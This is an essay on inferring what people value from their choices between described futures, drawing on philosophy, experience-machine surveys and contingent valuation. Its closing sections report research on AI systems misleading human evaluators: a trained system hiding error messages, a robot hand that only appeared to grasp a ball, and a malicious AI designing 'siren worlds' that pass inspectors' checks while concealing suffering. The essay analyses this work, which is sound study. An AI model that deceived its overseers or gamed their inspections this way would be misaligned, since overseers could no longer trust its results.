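Now take a respondent, Clara, who accepts every stipulation and never makes a mistake. She is asked about four worlds that differ only in whether they contain pleasure and whether they contain beauty. The two worlds with pleasure contain the same amount of it. These are her utilities:

| | No beauty | Beauty |
|---|---|---|
| **No pleasure** | 0 | 0 |
| **Pleasure** | 10 | 15 |

Two perfectly matched pairs of worlds can give different answers about whether Clara values beauty for its own sake. If the questioner adds beauty to the world with neither beauty nor pleasure, Clara's utility stays at 0. If the questioner adds beauty to the world with pleasure, Clara's utility rises by 5.

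No single weight for beauty can fit all four worlds. If Clara's utility were the sum of a weight for pleasure and a weight for beauty, the world with pleasure alone would set pleasure's weight at 10, and the world with beauty alone would set beauty's at 0. The world with both would then be worth 10, but she values it at 15.

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore calls a whole "organic" if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. His example is a person's consciousness of a beautiful object. The object has little value if nobody is aware of it, and awareness of a dull object may have little value too, but he thinks awareness of the beautiful object has a great deal. In *The Ideal*, he adds the case of someone who feels the emotion proper to Beethoven's Fifth Symphony without being conscious of any of its notes or of how they fit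 together. He also warns there against a mistake a questioner might make with Clara, which is to conclude that an enjoyment owes all its value to pleasure. Pleasure may be the only part that has any value by itself, but the enjoyment can owe its value just as much to the other parts.

The idea was not entirely new. Hurka (2003), in *Moore in the Middle*, quotes an earlier verdict that Moore had only found a fresh way to put "a very old truth." Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, mentions earlier discussions by Franz Brentano and introduces the issue by asking how the value of a life relates to the value of its days. The simplest answer is that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its days. To test whether someone agrees, we could offer them two lives made up of the same days in opposite orders, one that keeps improving and one that keeps getting worse. Anyone who prefers the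 improving life is not judging the lives by that sum alone.

Moore's principle also undermines a step in his own argument against Sidgwick. He decides that the unseen beautiful world is better than the ugly one, and infers that beauty must also add something to the value of a world full of people enjoying it. But he accepts in *The Ideal* that a whole can be better when something good is left out. Comparing empty worlds therefore can't establish what beauty adds to inhabited ones.

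Shelly Kagan criticised this kind of inference in his 1988 article "The Additive Fallacy". Philosophers often compare two cases that differ in one factor. If the factor makes a difference there, they conclude that it makes the same difference everywhere, and if it makes no difference, they conclude that it never matters. Both conclusions assume that each factor makes a separate contribution. Kagan points out that factors could combine in other ways, such as by multiplication, and then one may have no effect when another is zero. Clara's utilities follow this pattern, because beauty multiplies the value of pleasure by 1.5 and so adds no value when there is no pleasure.

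A questioner who tried beauty only in empty worlds would conclude that Clara is a hedonist. Testing each feature against several backgrounds avoids this mistake, but the number of worlds grows quickly. If each feature is either present or absent, two features make four worlds and ten make 1,024.

### Who gets the extra five?

Asking Clara about every background still wouldn't settle what she values for its own sake, because at least three accounts fit all her answers. In Moore's account, pleasure is worth 10, beauty is worth nothing, and the combination is worth a further 5. In the second, beauty is one of her terminal values and is worth 5, but only in a world with pleasure in it. In the third, she doesn't value beauty itself but values two kinds of pleasure, with ordinary pleasure worth 10 and pleasure in beautiful surroundings worth 15.

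If we count pleasure amid beauty and pleasure without it as separate features, Clara's utility is a simple sum. The value of the improving life is also a sum if we treat a day's place in the life as part of what makes the day good. So whether a person's values are a simple sum depends partly on how we divide the world into features. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on Moore's principle and begins by working out what kind of parts and wholes it is meant to cover. This has to come first because people who divide the same world differently can disagree about whether it contains an organic unity while agreeing about how good it is.

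We could also split the extra 5 evenly. Beauty adds 0 if it comes before pleasure and 5 if it comes after, an average of 2.5. Pleasure adds 10 if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, an average of 12.5. Game theorists use this rule, the Shapley value, to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. The shares add up to 15, but the rule gives beauty 2.5 even though Clara would give nothing for beauty alone. It is a convention for dividing the total, and we learn nothing more from it about what she wants.

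Moore's distinction between a part and a means is more useful. We lose nothing of value if we take away a means but keep what it was for, whereas if we take away a part, what remains is no longer the thing we valued. The questioner can therefore test whether something is only a means by offering the end without it. The brother who wanted to give his sister penicillin should not mind a future in which she recovers just as quickly without it. Clara, however, does mind when beauty disappears, even though the amount of pleasure stays the same. If she accepts that nothing else has changed, beauty is not merely a means for her. We can establish this from her choices, but not whether beauty is a terminal value or part of one.

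### Does a terminal value have to survive alone?

Moore's test depends on the assumption that anything good in itself would be good if it existed alone. Christine Korsgaard questioned this in "Two Distinctions in Goodness" (1983). She argued that whether we value something as an end or as a means is a separate question from whether its goodness comes from itself or from something else. We can value something as an end even if its value depends on conditions outside it.

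Kagan took up the point in "Rethinking Intrinsic Value" (1998), using the example of the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. A person may want the pen to survive for its own sake because of what Lincoln did with it. In a universe that had never contained anything but the pen, Lincoln would not have existed to use it, so the person would not have that reason to care about it. A matched pair suits this case better than isolation because it can keep the pen's history. Suppose the museum that holds the pen catches fire. In one future the pen survives, and in the other it burns and the curator secretly replaces it with a perfect copy. If the person prefers the future with the original, they probably don't value the pen only for the pleasure it gives visitors, who will never know the difference.

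Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, describes two views of intrinsic goodness that correspond to this dispute. On the strict view, a state's intrinsic goodness can't depend on its relations to other states, so the right test is a universe containing only that state. On a looser view, a state's intrinsic goodness is whatever share of the world's goodness we can attribute to it, even if that share depends on those relations. Hurka's example is the claim that pleasure is good only when a morally virtuous person feels it. On the strict view, the value must then belong to the combination of pleasure and virtue, while on the looser view the pleasure itself can be good when the person is virtuous.

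Ross changed his mind about the value of pleasure. In *The Right and the Good* he held that the goodness of pleasure, like that of virtue, is intrinsic to it. Later, in *Foundations of Ethics*, he said that the value of pleasure depends on whether it is right for us to take satisfaction in it, which rules out pleasure in cruelty.

If a terminal value is whatever a person wants for its own sake, the person doesn't have to want it when it is considered in isolation, so the pen qualifies. Beauty may also qualify for Clara. The questioner then can't expect to list her terminal values with a fixed number beside each.

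### What gambles add

Clara's utilities of 10 and 15 can't come from a simple ranking of the four worlds. To obtain them, the questioner has to offer her lotteries. She can have the world with pleasure alone for certain, or a lottery that gives her the world with both features with probability p and the world with neither otherwise. Suppose she is indifferent when p is 2/3. If the world with neither has utility 0 and the world with both has utility 15, then pleasure alone has utility

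2/3 × 15 + 1/3 × 0 = 10.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's choices among lotteries are consistent in certain ways, a utility function represents them, and it is unique except for its scale and zero point. If we double all of Clara's utilities and add 30, the worlds with no pleasure are at 30, pleasure alone is at 50, and both together are at 60. She is still indifferent at 2/3, because 2/3 × 60 + 1/3 × 30 = 50. The original 0 for the world with beauty alone therefore shows only that Clara likes it no better than the world with neither, not that she finds it worthless. Ratios between differences are meaningful because they are the same on either scale, where adding beauty to pleasure matters half as much to her as adding pleasure to nothing.

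Lotteries can also test whether the values of two features add up. Suppose one coin gives Clara both pleasure and beauty on heads and neither on tails, while another gives her pleasure alone on heads and beauty alone on tails. Each coin offers an even chance of pleasure and an even chance of beauty, so she would be indifferent between them if her utility were a sum of separate weights. But the first coin has an expected utility of 7.5, and the second has 5.

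A person who adds up the values of the two features but enjoys all-or-nothing gambles would also choose the both-or-neither coin, so that choice alone doesn't prove that the value of one feature depends on the other. Utilities derived from lotteries combine how much someone wants each world with how they feel about risk. Clara's ranking avoids this problem. She cares about beauty only when it comes with pleasure, and no separate weights for beauty and pleasure could produce that ranking.

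Lotteries can't distinguish between the three accounts of the extra 5, however, because the accounts agree on the utility of every world and therefore on the expected utility of every lottery over those worlds. No choice could rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's opposite planners either, but here all three accounts are sensible.

### Using ends to predict means

People use "utility function" for two different things. One is a terminal utility function, which assigns value to what a person ultimately cares about and can be very short. The other covers the person's preferences over particular world-states, meaning ways the whole world could be at a given time, and these can be endless even when the terminal function is short. For example, a woman who cared about only her own happiness and her family's would still prefer a world-state in which her boiler works to a similar one in which it doesn't,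 and one in which her son has passed his driving test to one in which he has failed. Each of these preferences depends on her beliefs about what will make her family happy.

De Font-Reaulx argues that value learning, the attempt to have AI systems learn what people want, suffers from ignoring this structure. His example is Miriam, who gets a flu shot because she doesn't want the flu. A utility function can assign a high number to being vaccinated and another to being free of flu, but the numbers can't express that she wants the shot because of the flu. He proposes to calculate the value of an outcome o as

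V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ).

Here r(o) is the value o has for the person in itself, and Impact(o, xᵢ) is how much o changes the expected value she gets from another outcome xᵢ, according to her beliefs.

Suppose the flu has a value of −100 for Miriam and its absence a value of 0, and she thinks her chance of catching it is 5% with the shot and 20% without (these numbers are invented). The expected values are −5 and −20, so the shot has an impact of 15. If being vaccinated has no value in itself, the shot's total value for her is also 15. If she believed she was immune anyway, that total would be 0. With a matched pair, the questioner tries to get the same result by telling Miriam that she will escape the flu in both futures, then asking whether she still wants the shot. If she doesn't quite believe this, some of the 15 will remain and r(o) will look bigger than it is.

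De Font-Reaulx mainly wants to predict values that people have never had a chance to reveal, especially about unprecedented events. Spotify can predict which new bands a listener will like from records of other people's tastes, but no such records exist for an unprecedented catastrophe. If an AI system concludes from Miriam's visit to the clinic only that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, it has no reason to expect her to avoid a coughing colleague, and it may expect her to want the shot even after the flu has died out. If it also represents why she wants the shot, it can get both predictions right. De Font-Reaulx thinks people predict one another's values this way, and that an AI system could infer that we would object to a new kind of catastrophe because it would destroy so much else we value.

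This is convincing for outcomes that matter to people mainly because of their effects. But the formula predicts how much a person values the means from how much they value the ends, and it takes r(o) as given. We can't infer whether Miriam would care about Moore's unseen mountains from how much she dislikes the flu, her employer and cold weather, so we would still have to ask her.

The formula also has no obvious place for what Clara wants. It gives beauty a single r(o), but beauty makes no difference to her in one world and is worth 5 in another. We could add "pleasure amid beauty" as another outcome with its own value. Beauty's value would then appear under Impact, because beauty makes that outcome more likely, and the calculation would treat beauty like Miriam's flu shot. But Miriam could avoid the flu without the shot, whereas Clara can't have pleasure amid beauty without beauty.

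## How reliable are people's answers in experiments?

The best-tested choice between futures is probably Robert Nozick's experience machine. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined that scientists could stimulate your brain to give you any experiences you wanted. You would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend while floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Every two years you would come out briefly to choose your next experiences. Everyone else could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay behind. Nozick asked whether you should plug in for life.

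He expected most people to refuse. The machine offers better experiences than ordinary life, so anyone who refuses seems to want something besides experiences, such as actually writing the novel. Many philosophers thought this refuted hedonism. Their argument goes from people's refusals to what they value, and then from what they value to what is good for them. As with Moore's two worlds, a questioner who only wants to know what people value can skip the second step. The first step is still difficult, because people may refuse for reasons that have little to do with valuing reality.

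Most people in these experiments refused to plug into the experience machine, as Nozick expected. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) asked 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students to choose, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. Hindriks and Douven (2018) used a shorter version of the story and found that 71% preferred reality.

### Reasons for refusing

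Weijers also asked the students to explain their choices. Of those who refused, 34% gave reasons that ignored something in the story, such as a worry that the machine would break down. Philosophers call this imaginative resistance. Some students said they had responsibilities to other people, although Nozick had tried to rule that out. Another 9% thought it would be depressing to come out every two years.

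Better wording can remove some of these reasons. In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick specified that the machine would run for the rest of a person's life without breaks, and that friendly, trustworthy beings from another galaxy would supply it. But even professional philosophers don't always ignore a worry when told to. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr 2018) compared philosophers with laypeople. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had failed to imagine the case as described, compared with 39% of the laypeople. One philosopher, for example, refused because his girlfriend would be sad.

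These misreadings can't explain most of the refusals, though. If we discard the third of Weijers's refusers who resisted the story, about 44 refusers and 13 students who accepted remain, so 77% still refuse. This check is rough, because some of those who accepted may have misread the story too, and Weijers admits that people can make up reasons after they have decided. What counts as a misreading is also debatable. He classed students who found the machine "scary or unnatural" as having overactive imaginations, but Nozick thought its artificiality was a reason to refuse.

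Other explanations are harder to spot in a written answer. Matthew Silverstein (2000) argued that people refuse because their desires were shaped by pleasure all along. In a weaker version, people refuse because the thought of climbing into the tank upsets them now, even though they would get pleasure from it later, just as they put off going to the dentist. Ben Bramble (2016) worried that a machine that makes its users forget how they got there might replace them with somebody else, in which case plugging in would be a kind of death. Respondents who believe this, even when the questioner stipulates that the user survives, would be refusing to die, and their answers would be little evidence of how much they value reality.

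### Waking up in the machine

The most researched explanation is status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for things to stay as they are. Most people who read Nozick's story assume they are living in reality, so refusing the machine also means keeping the life they have. In 1994, Adam Kolber proposed separating the preference for reality from the preference for one's current life by asking people whether they would leave a machine they were already in.

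Felipe De Brigard (2010) gave American undergraduates a story in which, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retold it, a stranger tells you that your brain was connected to an experience machine by mistake and that your whole life so far has been a computer program. He asked them whether they would like to be unplugged. Of the students who were told nothing about their real lives, 54% chose reality. Of those told that they were really in a maximum security prison, 13% did. Those told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco split evenly.

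The 13% comes from the prison version, where leaving the machine also means going to prison. Some accounts give only this figure and compare it with the large majority who refuse Nozick's machine, as if reversing the question had caused the whole drop. The groups were also small, with about 24 students in each, so the difference between 54% and 50% is one student.

De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they have been living, whether or not it is real. His results do suggest that familiarity matters, because a rich life in Monaco should have tempted more than half the group, but they also suggest that other things matter too. If people cared only about pleasure and keeping the life they knew, familiarity would have to be strong enough to make 84% of Weijers's participants turn down a large gain in pleasure in Nozick's version. It should then keep nearly everybody in the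 machine in the reversed version with no information about real life, where neither staying nor leaving offers an obvious gain in pleasure. Yet just over half chose to leave. Something else drew them towards reality, though it may have been curiosity, and this comparison is between different groups of people.

In another version, De Brigard told students that their real life was nothing like the one they had known, and 59% chose to stay in the machine. Basil Smith (2011) ran a similar version on a more varied group of people from two countries, with more emphasis on having to start life again, and 71% stayed. Smith denied that this was a bias, because leaving the machine meant losing everyone they knew and every place they were used to, and it can be rational to want to keep those.

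Smith's objection matters for using such answers to learn about values. Someone who stays in her current life because she loves the people in it reveals one of her values, but if she would stay in any life simply because it is the current one, her choice is a poor guide to what else she values. Reversing the question can't separate these motives, because her friends are part of whichever life is described as her current one. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still emphasises status quo bias and risk aversion, and also discusses people who find fulfilment in virtual worlds such as *Second Life*. His experiment doesn't support so strong a title, since at least four in ten of his students chose reality whenever it didn't mean going to prison.

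### Deciding for Boris

Weijers tried to write a question that favoured neither side. He described a stranger named Boris, who discovers that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. Respondents had to say which choice would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anybody else. Of 77 students, about 55% picked the machine. In a group that small, 55% is hard to distinguish from an even split, but it is well above the 16% who accepted Nozick's offer.

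In a later talk, *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) broke this 40-point difference into three parts. Removing distractions from the story accounted for 16 points, asking about a stranger for 12, and giving the stranger a history split between the machine and reality for another 12. The last change is the cleanest test of status quo bias. When Weijers first tried it, in 2011, the share choosing the machine rose from 48% of 93 students to 60% of 124, just short of statistical significance even on the more lenient of two tests. The evidence that status quo bias explains the other 24 points is therefore weaker than its reputation suggests.

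The answer about a stranger may not be the better guide to what someone values. Löhr notes that some people refuse the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it, which researchers have taken as a sign of bias. But a woman who gives up a comfortable job to write novels may advise a stranger to keep his, because she doesn't know whether he cares about novels and pleasure is a safe recommendation when she doesn't know his values. Weijers also asks respondents what is best for Boris, whereas in a choice between futures they say which one they would bring about. People can want a future that they don't think is best for the person living in it.

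Richard Rowland also noticed that Boris's life in the machine is far more enjoyable than his real one, so someone who values both reality and pleasure might pick the machine because reality is not worth that much misery. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. This time 73 of them (90%) chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought it would be safer or more pleasant.

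Rowland's respondents could not answer that the choice made no difference, which is what a hedonist should say about two equally happy lives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this omission serious enough to undermine the study. It is a flaw, but we can estimate its effect. If indifferent people choose at random, about half of them will choose the machine. So even if all eight people who chose the machine were indifferent, we would expect only about eight more among the 73 who chose reality, or roughly 16 of the 81 respondents in total. Only one of those 73 said in their explanation that the choice made no difference.

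The estimate fails if indifferent people break ties in favour of reality, and they have some reason to. Someone who is 95% sure that only pleasure matters still has a 5% doubt, and loses no pleasure by choosing reality when both lives are equally pleasant. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2014) raised a different worry, that we may prefer the real one of two equally pleasant lives on moral grounds, because a real life can help other people and a simulated one can't. This matters in a dispute about what is good for Boris. But if the aim is to find out what the respondent wants, a wish to be of real use to others is worth discovering, though it isn't the same as wanting contact with reality.

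### A pill, and friends who have already left

Hindriks and Douven tested whether people were put off by the equipment. When they replaced the machine with a pill that produced pleasant experiences, the share who accepted rose from 29% to 53%. People are used to pills, so some who refused the machine may have done so because they distrusted the technology. But the pill also requires people to give up less. They still meet their real friends and read real books, and lose only feelings that fit what happens. Someone can therefore value contact with reality and accept the pill, although Yudkowsky, who refused Greg Stock's pills that would produce the joy of discovery, would probably refuse this one too. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the 24-point rise came from removing the error caused by distrust and how much came from asking people to give up less.

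In 2019, Weijers reported a more informative comparison. He recruited 140 Americans online and asked whether, ignoring the effects on others, it would be best for them to enter a machine permanently. The machine would give them a more enjoyable life with enhanced versions of their favourite people, none of whom would be real. Of this group, 58% chose to stay out. He then asked another 101 people the same question, but added that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and were permanently out of reach. Only 32% of this second group chose to stay out.

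Weijers concludes that reality matters less to people than their relationships do. This may be right, but it doesn't help the hedonist, because the machine offers the same pleasant company in both versions. Someone who cares only about experiences has no more reason to enter it when their real friends are gone. If about a quarter of people will enter only then, those friends seem to have been what kept them out. The second version also removes any duties to those friends, which people may have failed to ignore in the first, and makes plugging in look normal. A third of the respondents still preferred reality, even without anyone they loved.

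| What people had to decide | Who answered | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to enter Nozick's machine | 79 students | 84% |
| Whether to leave the machine for an unknown real life | about 24 students | 54% |
| Whether to leave it for prison | about 24 students | 13% |
| Whether to leave it for wealth in Monaco | about 24 students | 50% |
| Boris's future, with far more pleasure in the machine | 77 students | 45% |
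| Boris's future, with equal happiness | 81 people online | 90% |
| Whether to enter a machine with simulated friends | 140 people online | 58% |
| The same, after their real friends have left | 101 people online | 32% |

With results from 13% to 90%, no single percentage can measure how many people value reality for its own sake, but much of the spread makes sense if most people give reality some weight and few give it unlimited weight. Nearly everyone chooses it for Boris when he loses nothing by it, about half choose it when he loses a lot of pleasure, and hardly anyone chooses it when it means prison. Unequal pairs, like those for Ross's worlds, could measure how much weight each person gives it. The remaining differences between similar questions, such as the 26 points between the first and seventh rows of the table, are a reason not to trust any one wording, although those two questions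 also went to different kinds of people, about seven years apart.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Economists ran into a different problem with contingent valuation, in which they ask people what they would pay for a change to the environment, such as a cleaner river. In *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation* (1993), William Desvousges and colleagues reported a survey about putting nets over ponds of waste oil to keep migrating waterfowl from drowning in them. One group of respondents read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000, and a third 200,000. On average, the groups said they would pay $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

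The average offer rose by a tenth when the number of birds was a hundred times larger. People's concern doesn't have to be proportional to the number of birds, but if offers had grown by just half with each tenfold increase, they would have gone from $80 to $120 to $180.

Daniel Kahneman, Ilana Ritov and David Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argued that people who answer such questions are expressing an attitude and converting it into dollars. Respondents picture something like a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and how strongly they feel about it determines the sum. The number of birds isn't in the picture, so it has little effect. If this is right, the $80 is evidence that people care about drowning birds, but it would be a mistake to divide it by 2,000 and conclude that they value each bird at four cents.

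Economists who defended the method replied that this was a bad survey. Exxon, which faced claims over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, had paid for the research. The interviewers had also told people what share of the bird population would die, which was much less than 1% in the first version, less than 1% in the second and about 2% in the third. Someone who paid attention to the percentages could reasonably have treated all three losses as very small.

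Richard Carson's *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997) lists more than thirty studies in which separate groups offered to pay more for larger benefits. In one, Californians considered a plan to speed up the recovery of wildlife from chemicals on the sea floor. Those who read that the chemicals were harming both fish and birds were willing to pay nearly twice as much as those who read about a smaller injury to fish alone. The respondents had a detailed description of a believable plan and knew what they would be paying for. Careful wording therefore reduces insensitivity to scale.

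How much this reduces the problem is still disputed. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the American government convened a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, which advised in 1993 that surveys should show an adequate response to scale. Desvousges and two other critics later objected that most tests only check whether people give a higher price for the larger good. A survey with enough participants could pass if they gave $80 for 2,000 birds and $95 for 200,000. But nobody can say how big the difference should be without already knowing how much people care about the extra birds. Some people who like having wolves in the woods don't want many more of them, so a flat or falling price isn't always a mistake.

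In the bird survey each person saw only one number, so nobody said that saving 2,000 birds was as good as saving 200,000. A choice between futures shows the same person both numbers, and if the nets cost the same either way, almost anyone would save the 200,000. This removes the most embarrassing version of the problem, but it reveals only which future the person prefers. To find out how much more they value saving 200,000 birds, the questioner has to compare the birds with something else, such as money or a hospital, and then the person can again respond to a vivid image instead of the number. Ruth's choice of the wilderness over slightly more wealth is open to the same doubt. The questioner could ask her again with a wilderness a tenth of the size, then a hundredth. If she gives up exactly the same amount of wealth for each, she is probably responding to the idea of wilderness, and her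 answer is weak evidence of how much wilderness she wants to exist.

But asking the same person about both sizes brings back the problem of consistency. She can see what the questioner is varying, and may name a larger sum for the larger wilderness because it would look silly not to, so economists prefer to test scale on separate groups. With a single respondent, the questioner can at best spread the questions out and hide them among others.

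### Saying and paying

The people who told the interviewers $80 didn't have to pay it. Economists call the difference between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice is real "hypothetical bias". They have measured it by asking some people to imagine paying for something and others to actually pay for it. In *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005), James Murphy and colleagues combined 28 such studies. In the median comparison, people's imaginary payments were 1.35 times their real ones. The average ratio was 2.6, because people exaggerated far more in a few comparisons.

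Wording also helps with this. Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor (1999), in *Unbiased Value Estimates for Environmental Goods*, read people a short speech explaining that respondents tend to overstate what they would pay, and asked them to answer as if the money were real. Their hypothetical votes on donating to good causes then matched the real votes of other groups. But when John List (2001) tried the speech at an auction of sports cards, it removed the exaggeration among ordinary collectors but not among experienced dealers. Researchers can instead ask people how certain they are and count only those who are very sure, but they need some real payments to decide how sure is sure enough.

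No such check is available for most of the choices in this method, because no questioner can really save a wilderness or connect someone to an experience machine. The best substitute is to study smaller choices that can be made real. Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, told students that a machine was about to give a painful electric shock to a cage of five mice. By pressing a button, they could send the shock to a different cage with a single mouse in it. Of the students who only imagined this, 66% said they would press the button. Of those who stood in front of live mice and believed the machine was real, 84% pressed it. (The machine didn't shock any mice.)

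People who overstate their donations seem to be making themselves look generous. The mouse experiment suggests that hypothetical answers don't always err in that direction, so a questioner can't simply correct for a consistent bias. More students were willing to cause harm themselves to reduce the number of mice in pain when the choice seemed real than when they only imagined it. The real choice also added things that the imagined one lacked, such as the sight of the animals and a countdown, so it isn't necessarily a better guide to what the students valued.

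Smith raised a related objection, that people filling in any survey about the experience machine can't put themselves in the state of mind of someone facing the decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this may be an advantage, since a person with the electrodes in front of them might panic. Both points could be right. A questionnaire is a poor way to predict what people would do if they were really offered the machine, but when the aim is to learn what they value, fear in the moment is another source of choice noise. Respondents also face no penalty for answering carelessly or flattering themselves, and rewording the question won't change that.

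### Rating utopias

Most experiments change one part of a life or a landscape. Some researchers and writers have asked about the future of the whole world, where people have much less to base their answers on. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, has had people rate short descriptions of utopias. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021), he suggests that such descriptions put readers off because they sound dull, homogeneous and alien. Conflict and difficulty make good stories, so a world without them seems to lack something. A single vision of the good life leaves out most people's favourite things. Any world very different from ours lacks the familiar people and places we love.

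A low rating for a utopia may reflect the description more than the world it describes. Readers can also object to a feature the writer never intended, such as everyone having to live the same way. Unlike a choice, a rating also doesn't require people to give anything up. Someone can give a peaceful world and an adventurous world four out of five each, and we won't know which she would create if she could have only one.

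*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) suggests that people asked to picture utopia might describe a society like our own, without its most glaring flaws and with plenty of what we already want. MacAskill thinks the best achievable futures may be far better. In a conversation with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he argued that philosophers' utopias quickly come to look dystopian because we don't yet know what an ideal future is like. If he is right, people's choices among described utopias are a better guide to what they want fixed today than to what they would want in the end.

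Preferring a future that resembles the present could be another case of status quo bias. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006) proposed a general check for this bias, the reversal test, which works much like De Brigard's experiment. When someone objects to a change in one direction, the questioner asks whether they would welcome a change in the other. For example, if a respondent dislikes a future in which people live for 300 years, the questioner can ask whether she would prefer one in which they live for 40. If she rejects that too, she needs a reason to think the present lifespan is about right. She may have one, since longer lives could leave less room for new people. The test can show that a preference needs explaining, but not whether the explanation is a bias or a value.

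Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber found that answers about the future of humanity can depend heavily on what a question brings to mind. For *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), they asked people to compare three futures: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked which difference was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or that between 80% dead and extinction. Fewer than a quarter chose the second. When the question reminded people to consider the long-term consequences, about half did. When it added that humanity would otherwise have a very long and extremely good future, about three quarters did.

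The reminder about long-term consequences seems to have corrected an oversight, because people who think only of the deaths will naturally find the first 80% worse than the last 20%. By contrast, the promise of a wonderful future added a fact that was missing from the original question, and this made extinction a greater loss. The answers people gave after that promise are evidence of how they value a future that is certain to be wonderful, but the people who answered the original question may have been imagining a much worse one.

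## What if the person cannot see everything in the future they choose?

A questioner can supply a missing fact, as the researchers did with the promise of a wonderful future, but only if the questioner knows it matters. No description covers everything in a future, and the respondent may care more about something it leaves out than about anything it mentions.

### A genocide nobody points out

John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, imagines an AI system that tries to find out what he wants by showing him snapshots of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. He can't take in a whole world, so he looks at some pictures, videos and descriptions. In one world a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country, and in the other there is none. Unless the system already treats this difference as important enough to point out, he probably won't notice it and will rank the two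 worlds about equally, although he would prefer the one without the genocide. If the system happens to include mass graves, probably in pictures of news broadcasts, he will rank those worlds low. The system may then conclude that he wants genocides kept out of the news rather than prevented.

The argument starts from the idea that people care about how things are as well as how they seem, which the forged letters case suggested. Wentworth wants people he will never meet to be happy, but another person's happiness is a latent variable, something he can't observe and has to infer. An apparent smile is evidence of happiness, but it could be a grimace, and more footage of the same face might not show which it is. A map of every molecule wouldn't be enough either, because he cares about people and trees rather than molecules, and somebody would still have to work out which molecules make up a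 happy person. When he ranks two worlds, he relies on his estimates of the latent variables, even though his preference is about their actual values.

The mother in that case didn't have this problem, because the questioner told her that the letters were forged. The method relies on a narrator who knows the important facts and reports them all. Wentworth's system can't be that narrator, because it doesn't yet know which facts are important to him.

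Suppose that Ruth's utility for a future of her country is its level of comfort, minus 100 if there is a massacre in a remote province. She sees pictures of three futures. When the pictures give no sign of a massacre, she still thinks there is a 2% chance of one. (These numbers are invented too.)

| Future | Comfort | Massacre? | In the pictures? | Ruth's estimate | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
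| A | 60 | No | No | 58 | 60 |
| B | 65 | Yes | No | 63 | −35 |
| C | 65 | Yes | Yes | −35 | −35 |

Ruth ranks B first, although A is better by 95 points. A questioner who assumes she saw everything would conclude from her choice of B over A that a massacre matters less to her than 5 points of comfort, and from her choice of B over C that she cares a great deal about whether pictures of it appear. The questioner would then give her a future in which the massacre happens but nobody photographs the graves.

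Ruth isn't being careless, so asking her again would not reveal the mistake.

People have made this kind of mistake while training real systems. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 simulation in which people judged videos of a robot hand learning to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the viewers approved because they thought it was holding the ball.

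In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study where such approval leads under a common method of training chatbots, in which people compare samples of a system's behaviour and the system learns to produce what they prefer. In their model, a person sees only part of what happened, estimates the rest, and chooses according to the noisy-choice formula. They prove that, if the same events always look the same to her, training on unlimited comparisons favours whatever she would estimate to be best.

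When the resulting system falls short of the best possible one, it does so in at least one of two ways. It may lead people to overestimate its results, like a program that botches an installation and hides the error messages. Or it may waste effort keeping people from underestimating them. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

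### Searching for the best-looking future

A machine that searches millions of futures for the ones people will like best tends to pick ones with hidden faults, while a questioner who writes two futures by hand has no particular tendency to do so. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the proof about opposite planners, calls a future that looks irresistible but hides something terrible a "siren world".

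Armstrong introduces the idea with a malicious AI system that has to submit its designs for future worlds to human inspectors. However clever the inspectors' checks are, they are far simpler than a whole world, so the system can design a world that passes them and fill everything they don't cover with suffering. Armstrong then drops the assumption of malice. If such worlds are possible, a thorough enough search for whatever passes the checks best can find one without anybody intending it.

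The search picks the worlds that look best, rather than picking at random from those that look good, and the best-looking worlds may be optimised entirely for appearance. The search may therefore miss honest good worlds even if they are much more common than siren worlds, as one might expect because it is easier to be happy than to fake happiness while suffering. People in a happy world don't go around announcing their happiness for the benefit of a possible observer. Armstrong calls worlds optimised to win over an inspector "marketing worlds". They need not hide anything terrible, but they may not be good either.

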